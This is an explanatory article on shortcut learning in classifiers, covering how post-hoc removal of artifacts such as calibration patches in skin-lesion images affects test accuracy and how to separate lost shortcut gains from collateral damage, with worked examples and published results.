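# When accuracy falls after a shortcut is removed: telling real damage from lost shortcut gains

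## What happens to test accuracy when a shortcut is removed from a trained model?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, for example photographs of moles into benign and malignant. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which pass an image through layers. Each layer turns its input into a new list of numbers, and the last layer produces a score for each class. During training, an algorithm adjusts the layers' weights until the scores agree with the known labels of the training images. Developers then measure accuracy, the share of correct answers, on test images not used in training.

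A network can reach high accuracy without having learned the task if it relies on a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the available data but is not part of the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many cases. Networks that recognised cows on grassland failed on cows in other places because they had used grass as the sign of a cow. A pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could then guess fairly well from that hospital's pneumonia rate. A visible or textual trace like this token is usually called an *artifact*.

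According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a shortcut harms a model when the feature it relies on changes or disappears from the data, so there is good reason to remove it before the model goes into use. Researchers can do this even after the model has been trained. Accuracy on the same test images often falls afterwards, and it is hard to know what the drop means.

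### Why an ordinary test set inherits the shortcut

Developers normally split their data at random into a training set and a test set. The test set can detect a network that has memorised its training images and cannot handle new ones, but not one that relies on a shortcut, because any regularity in the data ends up in both sets.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images made in the same way, but its accuracy fell to chance on images that broke the link between shape and position. It had learned the positions of the shapes and nothing useful about their appearance. At least three rules solve the original task: judging by shape, judging by position, and counting white pixels (the moons were smaller).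 All three pass a test on images made in the same way, so that test can't be used to determine which rule the network uses.

Test data in which the artifact goes with the label as it did in training form a *shared-correlation test set*. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that validation data, the images developers use to choose between versions of a model, often carry the same correlation. A shortcut can therefore survive every check in an ordinary development process. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic and was in fact reacting to its questioner's body language. Researchers now use the name for models that get the right answer in the same sort of way.)

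### The skin-lesion images

A collection of skin photographs from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) has become a standard case. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020) used it to train a network to separate benign from malignant lesions. They noted that coloured patches appear beside the lesion in about half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) explain in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer* that the patches are colour calibration charts. To find all the patches, Rieger and colleagues cut each image into segments of similar colour and picked out those that differed strongly from a typical skin tone.

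Bekkemoen and Langseth (2021), in *Correcting Classification*, give the make-up of the data as 21,654 images, of which 2,284 are malignant and 19,370 benign, with patches in 9,209 of the benign images. (Counts vary a little between papers. Rieger and colleagues report two fewer malignant images and two more benign ones, and Nauta and colleagues, with a later download, had 2,506 malignant images and 19,298 benign ones, 8,973 of these with a patch.) Following Delzer and Bender, one can sort the images into *groups*, where a group is all cases with the same label and the same artifact status:

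| | Patch present | Patch absent |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 9,209 | 10,161 |
| Malignant | 0 | 2,284 |

Every image with a patch in this collection is labeled benign, so a network could classify 42.5% of all the images correctly from the patch alone. The absence of a patch is a much weaker clue, raising the chance of malignancy from 10.5% to 18.4%.

A case is *aligned* if the presence or absence of the artifact points to the right label, and *conflicting* if it points to a wrong one. Here the aligned cases are the benign images with a patch and the malignant images without one. The benign images without a patch conflict only mildly, since most unpatched images are benign. A malignant lesion with a patch beside it would conflict severely, but the collection has no such image.

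A random test split contains no malignant images with a patch, because the full dataset has none. Bekkemoen and Langseth set aside 5% of the images, 1,083 in total, for testing. On average, such a sample holds about 461 benign images with a patch, 508 benign images without one and 114 malignant images without one. A clinic could easily produce a malignant image with a patch, for instance by photographing an undiagnosed lesion next to a calibration chart. Nauta and colleagues imitated this situation by pasting patches into malignant test images, and their classifier then changed its prediction to "benign" for 69.5% of the lesions it had previously classified correctly.

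All this assumes that the patch is irrelevant to the diagnosis. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) note in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that the line between an artifact and a legitimate feature often depends on expert knowledge of the domain, and someone has to rule out that an artifact carries real clinical information before treating it as a shortcut.

### Removing a shortcut after training

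The obvious remedy is to delete every image with a patch and retrain the network. For the ISIC data, that would discard nearly half of the benign lesions, and Anders and colleagues add that retraining a large network may take too much computation. Fine-tuning instead continues training briefly under a changed objective, such as one that penalises attention to the patch. *Post-hoc removal* takes less computation than either. It suppresses a feature inside a trained model by projection or pruning, without retraining the whole model.

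Anders and colleagues introduced a widely used form of projection called Projective Class Artifact Compensation, or P-ClArC. It works on *activations*, the lists of numbers that a layer produces for an image. The user picks a layer, often a deep one, and treats everything up to it as a feature extractor and everything after it as the part that makes the decision.

1. Collect images with the artifact and images without it, pass them through the network, and record the activation *a* of each at the chosen layer. Both sets should come from the same class. Delzer and Bender explain why: if the sets differ in class as well as in artifact, the difference between them mixes the two. In the ISIC data one would compare patched benign images with unpatched benign images, since adding malignant lesions to the unpatched set would make "patch" partly mean "benign".

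2. Estimate a direction *v*, a vector of length one that points from the activations without the artifact towards those with it. Anders and colleagues train a linear classifier to separate the two sets and take its weight vector. A later alternative uses the covariance between the activations and the artifact label, divided by the variance of the label, which for a yes-or-no label is simply the difference between the two average activations, and then scales the result to length one.

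3. Compute *z*, the mean activation of the artifact-free cases.

4. Insert a new step after the chosen layer that replaces every activation *a* by

   *a* − *v* *v*ᵀ(*a* − *z*).

In the formula, *a* − *z* is the difference between this image's activation and the average for artifact-free images. Multiplying it by *v*ᵀ gives a single number, its component along the artifact direction *v*. Multiplying that number by *v* turns it back into a vector, and subtracting this vector from *a* makes the activation's component along *v* equal to that of *z*. Components at right angles to *v* do not change. Every image, with or without a patch, then has the same value along *v*, so later layers cannot use that value to tell images apart.

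In an invented example, suppose each image's activation has two numbers, the first responding to the patch and the second to how irregular the lesion is. Let *v* = (1, 0) and *z* = (1, 3). A patched benign image with activation (6, 2) becomes (1, 2), which removes the patch signal and keeps the irregularity intact. An unpatched malignant image at (1, 8) does not change.

None of these steps changes the model's weights. If a team fine-tunes the model afterwards, Delzer and Bender advise updating only the layers after the projection, because earlier layers could otherwise learn to encode the artifact along a new direction and undo the suppression.

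In pruning, an analyst instead finds the units that respond to the artifact and sets their output to zero. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), which describes a method for labelling what a network's units respond to, lists band-aids, rulers and colourful patches among the spurious concepts for ISIC. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies a similar idea to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A language model rated 4,096 components of CLIP's last four layers from 1 to 5 for how strongly they related to background or location, and the method zeroed every component rated 3 or more. These components were singular vectors, which are directions obtained by decomposing a weight matrix, rather than single units. If a component also responds to something useful, zeroing it removes that too.

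### What projection takes for granted

P-ClArC assumes that the artifact lies along a single direction, *v*, so that adding a patch to an image moves its activation along *v*. It also assumes that every other feature the network uses is orthogonal to *v*. If this second assumption holds, all artifact-free images have activations at about the same point along *v*, and the projection barely changes them. Anders and colleagues call the orthogonality assumption a strong one.

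Projecting out a single direction *v* depends on estimating *v* well. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) tested such estimates for another ISIC artifact, bright reflections on the skin. The researchers added reflections to clean images, recorded how the activations moved, and compared that movement with the estimated direction by cosine similarity (1 for a perfect match, 0 for unrelated directions). The covariance method reached 0.617 and the linear classifier only 0.343, even with matched pairs of images to learn from. If the estimate is off, or if the artifact occupies several directions, some of the shortcut survives the projection.

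Orthogonality also failed to hold in the same study. Images without reflections varied considerably along the reflection direction, and those with pale skin or white skin patches scored high on it. Such features may well matter for a diagnosis. In the invented example, an equivalent case would be an unpatched malignant lesion at (4, 8), where the extra 3 comes from some property of the skin. Projection removes the 3 and moves the lesion to (1, 8). If the later layers had used the 3 to recognise cancer, the model's answer may flip. Bareeva and colleagues call such harm to artifact-free images "collateral damage".

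With more than two classes, removing a shortcut for one class can also reduce accuracy on another. Bareeva and colleagues give the example of a network that relies on hurdles to detect horses. Hurdles have stripes, so the network's activations for them partly resemble those for zebras. Suppressing the hurdle direction in every image can therefore make zebras harder to recognise, even if that direction was estimated accurately.

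### One fall in accuracy, two possible causes

If a team projects the patch out of a skin-lesion network and tests it on the original held-out images, accuracy will probably fall, even if the removal worked as intended. Before the removal, the network could classify more than four in ten test images from the patch alone. Now it has to judge those lesions by their appearance, and it gets some of them wrong. The removal was meant to improve results on malignant lesions with a patch beside them, but the test set contains no such images, so any improvement there cannot raise the score. Bekkemoen and Langseth found this pattern after a different kind of correction, a brief fine-tuning in which annotators had marked the patches as irrelevant on 292 training images. The corrected model scored worse than the original when the test included patched images and better when it did not.

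Removing a shortcut can also destroy features the network needed. Bareeva and colleagues planted a green box in some synthetic bird pictures of one class and changed their labels to a second class, so the network learned to treat the box as a sign of the second class. The estimated box direction overlapped with the genuine features of that class. Projecting that direction out reduced accuracy on pictures without a box from 98.8% to 40.1%, because the corrected network assigned many birds of the second class to the first. The shortcut had not helped with those pictures before, so the whole loss was damage.

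These explanations lead to opposite decisions. If the network has only lost the accuracy it gained from the patch, the team should keep the correction, because discarding it would bring back a model that may call a cancer benign because of a calibration chart. If the projection has removed features of the lesions themselves, the team should discard it or look for a more precise one. Both can happen in the same network, and accuracy on the ordinary test set falls in all of these cases.

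## Why can a successful correction lower test accuracy, and how much of a drop is damage?

Nobody knows in advance how much of a real network's accuracy came from a shortcut, so any method of dividing a drop into damage and lost shortcut gains is hard to check. In a small invented task, we can calculate everything exactly, including the best possible classifier and the effect of each correction. The task below has one piece of real evidence and one artifact.

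### One real clue and one artifact

Suppose that two classes, A and B, are equally common, and that each image yields a measurement *x*, the real evidence. In both classes *x* is normally distributed with variance 1, but its mean is +0.84 in class A and −0.84 in class B. (The figures below use the more precise value 0.8416.) A classifier that chooses A whenever *x* is positive, and B otherwise, is right 80% of the time, because 80% of each class's distribution lies on the correct side of zero.

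An artifact also appears on 90% of the class A images and 10% of the class B images. Within each class, it is independent of *x*. The best classifier for these data uses both *x* and the artifact, and one can find it by computing the *log-odds* of class A, the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's.

1. The evidence contributes the logarithm of the ratio of the two bell curves' heights at *x*. This is [(*x* + 0.84)² − (*x* − 0.84)²]/2, which simplifies to 1.68*x*.

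2. The artifact is nine times as common in class A as in class B, so its presence contributes ln(0.9/0.1) = +2.2. Its absence contributes ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.2.

3. The classes are equally common and the two clues are independent within each class, so the contributions add up. The log-odds are 1.68*x* + 2.2 with the artifact and 1.68*x* − 2.2 without it.

4. The classifier chooses A when the total is positive. With the artifact, that means any *x* above −1.31. Without it, *x* has to exceed +1.31.

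*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proves step 3 in general. When a stable feature and an unstable one are independent given the label, the log-odds of the label given both features are the sum of the log-odds given each, minus the log-odds of the class itself (zero here).

Ordinary training pushes networks towards such a rule. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, point out that unconstrained training fits the scores of each artifact group to how common the disease is in that group. In the example, 90% of the images with the artifact belong to class A, which corresponds to log-odds of 2.2.

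Class A images with the artifact are aligned. They now only need an *x* above −1.31 to be classified correctly, and 98.4% of them have one. Class A images without the artifact are conflicting and need an *x* above +1.31, which only 32.1% have. The same percentages hold for class B. On a shared-correlation test set, 90% of the images are aligned, so accuracy is 0.9 × 98.4% + 0.1 × 32.1% = 91.8%. On a balanced test set, half are aligned and accuracy is 65.3%, well below what *x* alone would give.

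No classifier can beat 91.8% on data with this make-up, because the rule is already the best one for such data. Even a good correction that changes the model's answers can therefore only lower the model's expected score on that data or leave it unchanged.

### The harmful correction has the smaller drop

A clean correction to this model deletes the artifact's contribution and leaves 1.68*x*. The model then classifies by the real evidence and scores 80% on both test sets, because its answers no longer depend on the artifact.

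The harmful correction instead replaces *x* with random noise of mean 0 and variance 1, which carries no information about the class, and keeps the artifact's ±2.2. The model now follows the artifact except when the noise outweighs it, which happens 9.6% of the time. It gets 90.4% of aligned cases and 9.6% of conflicting ones right. Its accuracy is therefore 82.3% on the shared-correlation test set and 50%, the chance level for two equally common classes, on the balanced one.

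| Model | Shared-correlation test set | Balanced test set | Drop on the shared-correlation test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Clean correction | 80.0% | 80.0% | 11.8 points |
| Harmful correction | 82.3% | 50.0% | 9.5 points |

A team that chose the correction with the smaller accuracy drop on its ordinary test set would choose the harmful one. If the correction sets *x* to zero for every image instead of adding noise, the model relies on the artifact alone. It still scores 90%, a drop of only 1.8 points, although it can no longer do the task at all.

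Kina and Petersen's experiment on chest X-rays shows the same pattern as the clean correction. The disease was pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the artifact was the chest drain used to treat it. In the training images, 75% of the patients with the disease had a drain. Kina and Petersen measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is chance). An ordinary network reached 0.995 on aligned cases and 0.23 on conflicting ones. After they adjusted the scores separately for images with and without a drain, to reflect the same disease rate in both groups, both AUROCs were 0.73.

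In the worked example, the corresponding AUROCs are 0.999 and 0.26 for the original model, and both are 0.88 after the clean correction. On aligned cases alone, the adjustment to the X-ray network looks like severe damage, yet it changed nothing inside the network that detects disease. The test sets were small (100 images), and the method works only if someone can tell at the time of use whether a drain is present.

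### Splitting the drop into two parts

Write S for accuracy on the shared-correlation test set and B for accuracy on the balanced one. The shortcut gain is S − B, and collateral damage is the fall in B. Then

S(before) − S(after) = [(S − B)(before) − (S − B)(after)] + [B(before) − B(after)],

or, in words, **total drop = shortcut gain lost + collateral damage**. The B terms cancel, so the equation holds for any model and any correction. It is this reference's own bookkeeping and not an established result from the literature.

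| Correction | Total drop | Shortcut gain lost | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 11.8 | 26.5 | −14.7 |
| Harmful | 9.5 | −5.8 | 15.3 |

The original model's shortcut gain was 91.8 − 65.3 = 26.5 points. The clean correction removes all of it. Its collateral damage is negative, meaning that the model improved on the balanced test set by 14.7 points, so the total drop is much smaller than the lost gain. The harmful correction increases the shortcut gain from 26.5 to 32.3 points because the model depends on the artifact even more. This increase offsets part of the 15.3 points of damage, so the total drop is smaller than the damage.

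If there is no shortcut in the data, S and B are the same and any drop has to be damage. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) tests a training method that makes a network less sensitive to shortcut features. One of its test datasets is ColorMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits in which the experimenters control how closely colour goes with the label. When colour carried no information, the method scored 69% against 74% for ordinary training, and that five-point drop can't be lost shortcut gain. The paper treats it as a modest and expected effect of the constraint, which may be fair, but a user of the method would be accepting that loss on every dataset without knowing whether there was anything to correct.

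Collateral damage in this sense is a net figure, so a value of zero can hide real harm. Suppose a third correction removes the artifact completely but also weakens the real evidence, moving the class means of *x* from ±0.84 to ±0.39 while the variance stays at 1. The model then scores 65.3% on both test sets. Its balanced accuracy has not changed, so the table would show no damage and 26.5 points of lost gain. But the correction has removed more than half of the distance between the class means, and the benefit of dropping the artifact happens to cancel that harm.

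### Is a lost shortcut gain a loss?

The clean correction lowered accuracy by 11.8 points on data that resemble the training data. If the model will only be used on such data, its users are worse off. Otherwise, which model is better depends on how likely the correlation is to hold. The original model's accuracy depends on the share of aligned cases. It equals the clean correction's 80% when that share is 72%, and is lower when the share is smaller. If the correlation reversed and only 10% of cases were aligned, the original would score 38.8%.

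Published experiments match the arithmetic. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) reports results on balanced test data, reversed test data, and matched test data, in which the shortcut goes with the label as in training. The methods that did not try to remove the shortcut did best on the matched data.

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* argues that an unstable feature still carries information, which a model could use properly if it could learn how the feature behaves in the new setting. In one of the paper's synthetic tasks, which resembles the worked example, a stable feature agrees with the label 75% of the time. An unstable one agrees 95% or 70% of the time in the two training sets but only 10% of the time in the test set. Ordinary training scored 9.9% on the test set, and a method that looks for stable features scored 74.9%. The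 paper's method reached 89.2% by using the stable predictions to infer, without any test labels, that the unstable feature now usually disagreed with the label. So ignoring a shortcut does not always give the best accuracy. But the method needs unlabelled data from the new setting and a stable predictor whose probabilities match how often it is right. In theory, that predictor can be barely better than chance if there is enough unlabelled data.

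There is a good argument for the clean correction when nobody knows what the correlation will be. In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022) consider data in which the artifact and the label are correlated but neither causes the other. They prove that the best predictor for data with the correlation removed uses only the real evidence, and that its expected error stays the same however strong the correlation is. In the example, this predictor scores 80% at every correlation strength.

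### Which model should a corrected model be compared with?

The identity compares the corrected model with the original. One could also compare it with a model trained on data without the shortcut, which in the example would score 80% on the balanced test set. The third correction above did no damage relative to the original, but it is 14.7 points short of the model trained without the shortcut.

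Some papers combine both baselines in a single score. *AbsTopK* (2025) studies sparse autoencoders, networks that break up a larger model's activations into many separate features, and tests whether deleting chosen features makes a biased classifier less biased. The score is the improvement in accuracy after deletion, divided by the improvement from using a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. With the balanced accuracies of the worked example, the clean correction scores (80 − 65.3)/(80 − 65.3) = 1, the third correction 0 and the harmful one about −1.

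A corrected model may score below a shortcut-free baseline for reasons other than the correction. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained some image networks on clean data and others on data with a planted shortcut, such as a faint digit in the corner of each picture that gave away its class, and tested both on clean images. They also combined the two kinds of training within a single network. If the early layers have learned from shortcut data and the later layers from clean data, any remaining excess error shows that the early layers no longer supply features the task needs. This loss, which they call *core feature forgetting*, occurred throughout the network but mostly in the deeper layers.

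If a network never learned to recognise the lesion properly, projecting out the patch won't teach it to. Its shortfall against a clean network existed before the correction, and blaming the correction would lead a team to reject a harmless projection. Kina and Petersen's X-ray network did keep useful features, since its AUROC on conflicting cases rose to 0.73 without retraining. We would need the AUROC of a network trained without the drain correlation to know whether 0.73 is the best achievable on such images.

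The right baseline is therefore the original model for measuring what the correction did, and the shortcut-free model for judging whether the result is good enough to use. The shortcut-free model is often hard to get. For the skin-lesion data, it would be a network trained without the patched images, and the smaller training set would cause some of its errors.

### A source of avoidable damage

Some corrections lower accuracy more than they need to because they require a model's answers to be independent of the artifact *across all cases* rather than *within each class*. Independence within each class means that the model is right equally often with and without the artifact on class A images, and likewise on class B images. The clean correction meets this requirement. Independence across all cases means that the model chooses A equally often for images with and without the artifact. The clean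 correction does not meet this requirement, since it chooses A for 74% of images with the artifact and 26% of images without it. This difference arises because most images with the artifact belong to class A.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that independence across all cases has a minimum price. Their subject was fairness, with a sensitive attribute such as sex or race where the example has an artifact. Let p1 be the share of class A among cases with the artifact and p0 the share among cases without it, and let e1 and e0 be the model's error rates on the same two sets. Then

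e0 + e1 ≥ |p0 − p1|.

To prove this, suppose the model chooses A for a share *r* of the cases with the artifact. Its error rate on those cases is at least |p1 − *r*|, because the share of A answers differs from the share of A labels by that amount. Independence means that the model chooses A equally often in the cases without the artifact, so e0 is at least |p0 − *r*|. The two error rates therefore add up to at least |p1 − *r*| + |p0 − *r*|, which can't be smaller than |p0 − p1|.

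In the worked example, p1 = 0.9 and p0 = 0.1, so the error rates on images with and without the artifact add up to at least 0.8. The two groups are equally common, so the average error is at least 40% and accuracy on the shared-correlation test set is at most 60%. A model that ignores the artifact reaches 80%.

The cap assumes a model that could classify every image correctly but mislabels some to even out the totals. The best rule that evens out the totals using only *x* and the artifact scores 58.8%. It requires *x* to be above +0.72 when the artifact is present and above −0.72 when it is absent, so the artifact makes a positive prediction less likely. It gets 54.9% of aligned cases and 94.1% of conflicting ones right, and scores 74.5% on the balanced test set. The drop to 58.8% is 33 points, of which only 11.8 were necessary.

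The skin-lesion collection gives a similar result. None of the patched lesions and 18.4% of the unpatched ones are malignant. Even if a network could diagnose perfectly, it would have to get at least 7.8% of the images wrong for its answers to be independent of the patch across the whole collection. It would reach that minimum by calling 18.4% of the patched lesions malignant. Zhao and Gordon add that their bound gives both sets equal weight regardless of size, so a model can have a low overall error while making most of its errors on the smaller set.

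In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of independence on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks, with sex or race as the attribute. For the main comparison, they widened the gap in base rates by deleting half of the positive cases from the group that had fewer. Independence across all cases lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.19 on the tabular datasets. The largest drop was on a Dutch dataset, where AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.71, but only to 0.89 with independence within each class. On the X-rays, both kinds lowered AUROC by about 0.01. No method removed the attribute completely, so full independence might have lowered AUROC more. Independence within each class can also make a model's confidence match its accuracy less well.

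*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that demanding both kinds at once removes all predictive signal when base rates differ. In the worked example, if a feature has the same distribution with and without the artifact inside each class, its overall distribution is a mixture of 90% class A's and 10% class B's for images with the artifact, and the reverse for images without it. These two mixtures must also be identical, which is possible only if the feature has the same distribution in classes A and B and therefore carries no information about the class.

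Methods that erase a concept from a model's activations can have this problem even when nobody has asked for independence across all cases. In the example, *x* averages +0.67 among images with the artifact and −0.67 among images without it, although the artifact has no effect on *x* in either class. A method that removes everything that varies with the artifact will remove this difference too, and some of the real evidence with it. Delzer and Bender advise estimating the artifact's direction from images of a single class, which avoids this.

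Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, measured the effect on short biographies, where the task was to recognise professors and the concept to remove was gender. They varied how often professors were men in the training data, and tested on data in which gender and profession were unrelated. As the correlation grew, two standard erasure methods (LEACE and SAL) removed more of the information about profession. Their own method, SPLICE, removes the same concept but preserves the covariance between the activations and the task label, and its overall and worst-group accuracy held up better. They also prove that all three methods lead to the same predictions if the final classifier is refitted without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). SPLICE therefore mostly saves information that a fixed or regularised final layer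 would otherwise fail to use.

Makar and colleagues avoid the problem by reweighting the data first. Each training case's weight is the frequency of its label times the frequency of its artifact status, divided by the frequency of the two together. In the example, an aligned image gets a weight of 0.56 and a conflicting one a weight of 5. In the weighted data the artifact is equally frequent in both classes, so p0 equals p1, the floor is zero, and requiring independence across all cases doesn't hurt the model. They show that the same penalty without the weights gives inaccurate models. But weighting uses the data less efficiently. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, 100 of these images are equivalent to about 36 equally weighted ones.

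### How language researchers explained the drop in 2019

He, Zha and Wang (2019) found the same problem in text in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers wrote many of the contradictions by adding a negation, so the word "not" became a shortcut for "contradiction".

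Their method, DRiFt, first trains a biased model on inputs that can't be sufficient for the task, such as the second sentence alone. It then trains a full model on what the biased model leaves unexplained, by adding the two models' scores during training. After training, it discards the biased model. In the worked example, the biased model would learn the artifact's ±2.2 and the full model would learn 1.68*x*, so discarding the biased model would give the clean correction.

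Accuracy on the ordinary test sets fell. On SNLI, a standard dataset for the task, the language model BERT went from 90.8% to between 84.7% and 89.8%, depending on the biased model. A weaker model that compares the sentences word by word went from 85.3% to as low as 62.6%. He and colleagues gave two reasons for expecting this:

- DRiFt assumes that the data will change, so it does not optimise performance on the training distribution.
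- It makes less use of the data, because examples that the biased model already predicts well contribute little or nothing to training.

A drop in accuracy caused by using less data is real damage, because the model learns less about the task than it could have. Any drop that comes from not optimising for the training distribution is lost shortcut gain and isn't worth recovering.

The paper's figures don't divide the drop between damage and lost shortcut gains, but its other experiments give some idea. One used a challenge set of sentence pairs that share most of their words without one implying the other. On one subset, the version of DRiFt that uses only the second sentence raised BERT's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for recognising non-implications from 7.8 to 79.8. The same version lowered BERT's performance by only 0.2 points on the ordinary development data of MNLI,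 the dataset BERT had been trained on.

A correction can also lower accuracy by leaving the model fewer examples to learn from. The researchers added a shortcut to SNLI by putting a word before the second sentence of each pair. In a chosen share of the training examples, that word named the correct label. The word was random in the test set, so the shortcut gave no gain there for a correction to remove. The researchers then dropped every training example in which the word gave the answer away, which is the ideal correction for this shortcut. The resulting model was more accurate than an ordinarily trained one at every share, but its accuracy still fell when the share was high because few examples were left. More examples in which the word conflicts with the label could repair this loss, unlike the loss of features destroyed by a bad projection.

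Shrinking the data can't explain all of the harm. He and colleagues also tried the cruder approach of deleting every example that a biased model got right and training on the rest. With a biased model that saw the words of both sentences but not their order, one network fell from 88.0% to 22.2% on SNLI, where always giving the most common answer scores 34.2%. A model that merely lacked data should end up near 34%. Training only on examples where the word cues fail probably taught the network to predict the opposite of what those cues suggest, much as the artifact-independent rule in the worked example does. Removing a shortcut can also lower accuracy in another way. A Stanford AI Lab article explains Khani and Liang's finding that, in linear regression with more features than training examples, deleting a spurious feature can raise the error even when the remaining features are intact and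 fully determine the answer.

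## What does accuracy on artifact-free cases show?

The simplest way to look for real damage is to compare accuracy before and after the correction on the test images that don't contain the artifact. A network can't exploit the artifact on these images, so if its accuracy on them falls, it seems to have lost something it needed for the task. The team needs no new images, only a reliable way to find the artifact.

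### The "no patches" test

Rieger and colleagues introduced this check for the ISIC skin lesions. They reported each result once for all test images and once, under the label "no patches", for the test images without a patch. During training, their correction, CDEP (contextual decomposition explanation penalization), splits the network's output scores into a part that comes from the patch's pixels and a part that comes from the rest of the image. It penalises the network whenever the patch's part differs from zero. They compared CDEP with ordinary training, ordinary training without the patched images, and RRR, an older method that penalises a network if small changes to the patch's pixels would change its output.

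| Training method | AUROC, unpatched | F1, unpatched | AUROC, all images | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, without patched images | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| RRR | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |

(Rieger and colleagues later corrected their published scores, and these are the corrected ones. Singh, Ha and Yu (2021), in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, print higher figures for the same experiment, such as 0.93 for ordinary training on unpatched images.)

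No malignant image has a patch, so the two versions of the test set differ only in their benign images. The AUROC on all images is therefore a weighted average of the AUROC against patched benign images and the AUROC against unpatched ones. Patched images make up 47.5% of the benign images in the whole collection. If the test set has the same share, then for ordinary training 0.93 = 0.475 × *r* + 0.525 × 0.87, where *r*, the AUROC against patched images, is about 1.00. The same calculation gives at least 0.98 for the other three methods. Every network separated patched images from malignant ones almost perfectly, so a change in AUROC on the harder, unpatched images changes the AUROC on the full test set by only about half as much.

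CDEP lowered neither score. RRR lowered the AUROC on unpatched images from 0.87 to 0.75, and Rieger and colleagues concluded that penalising gradients had kept the network from learning relevant features. The penalty may not be the only cause of the drop, because memory limits forced them to train the RRR network with small batches and a very low learning rate. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) reports that, in a different set-up with a smaller network, a gradient penalty raised accuracy on the worst group from 55.9% to 60.2%.

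### Projection on skin lesions and synthetic birds

Bareeva and colleagues found much larger losses when they applied plain projection, P-ClArC, to networks for ISIC2019, a collection of 25,331 skin images in eight diagnostic classes. They suppressed three artifacts at once: band-aids, skin markers and bright reflections. With several artifacts, P-ClArC puts their directions side by side as the columns of a matrix *V* and replaces each activation *a* by

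*a* − *V*(*V*ᵀ*V*)⁻¹*V*ᵀ(*a* − *z*).

This gives every image the same position as *z*, the artifact-free average, along all the directions at once. The factor (*V*ᵀ*V*)⁻¹ accounts for overlap between the directions. The projection overwrites more of the activation when the list of artifacts is longer.

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3% | 51.5% | 82.0 | 8.5 |
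| ResNet18 | 83.3% | 61.0% | 79.4 | 21.5 |
| VGG16 | 79.5% | 63.8% | 73.2 | 30.9 |

On artifact-free images, EfficientNet-B0 still had an accuracy of 51.5%, but its F1 score of 8.5% shows that it was giving every image the same label. Bareeva and colleagues do not state how they averaged F1, but a simple average over the eight classes fits. If the network gives every image one label and 51.5% of the images belong to that class, precision for the class is 0.515 and recall is 1, so its F1 is 2 × 0.515/1.515 = 0.68. The other seven classes score zero, so the average over all eight is 0.085, matching the reported score. Ordinary moles make up about half of ISIC2019, so the network was almost certainly labeling every lesion a mole. Its class-mean accuracy would have been 12.5%, no better than guessing.

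The results were even worse on the synthetic birds. Bareeva and colleagues generated ten classes of birds, placed up to ten background objects in half of the training images of one class, and then projected out all ten objects. Accuracy on artifact-free birds fell from 93.3% to 3.6% for ResNet18, from 91.8% to 4.6% for VGG16 and from 86.6% to 10.7% for EfficientNet-B0. The ResNet18 result is well below the 10% expected from guessing, apparently because the corrected network assigned every bird to the class with the added objects. That class has few artifact-free test images because many of its birds come with an object. By the same arithmetic, a network that gives every bird the label of a class with 3.6% of the images has an average F1 of (2 × 0.036/1.036)/10 = 0.7%, which matches the reported figure. The corrected network also classified every bird with an artifact correctly, and all of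 those belong to that one class. The artifact-free birds used to compute *z* came from that class too, which would explain the direction of the shift if the artifact directions overlap with those that distinguish the classes.

Overall accuracy on artifact-free images can hide a collapse of this kind when it affects only one class. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) describes tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. In these tests, a pattern appeared on some training images of a single class.

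| Accuracy | CIFAR-10 before | CIFAR-10 after | ImageNet before | ImageNet after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test set | 94.0% | 88.3% | 69.0% | 66.8% |
| Affected class, images without the pattern | 94.4% | 16.9% | 81.3% | 8.3% |

On ImageNet, P-ClArC stopped the model from predicting the affected class at all, whereas with the birds it had made the model assign every image to the affected class. Other ImageNet classes must have lost accuracy too, since one class in a thousand can account for less than 0.1 of the 2.2 points lost overall. These figures probably make projection look worse than it has to be, because the paper used P-ClArC as a baseline for its own method and P-ClArC had only 20 cleaned images.

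### The absence of an artifact is also evidence

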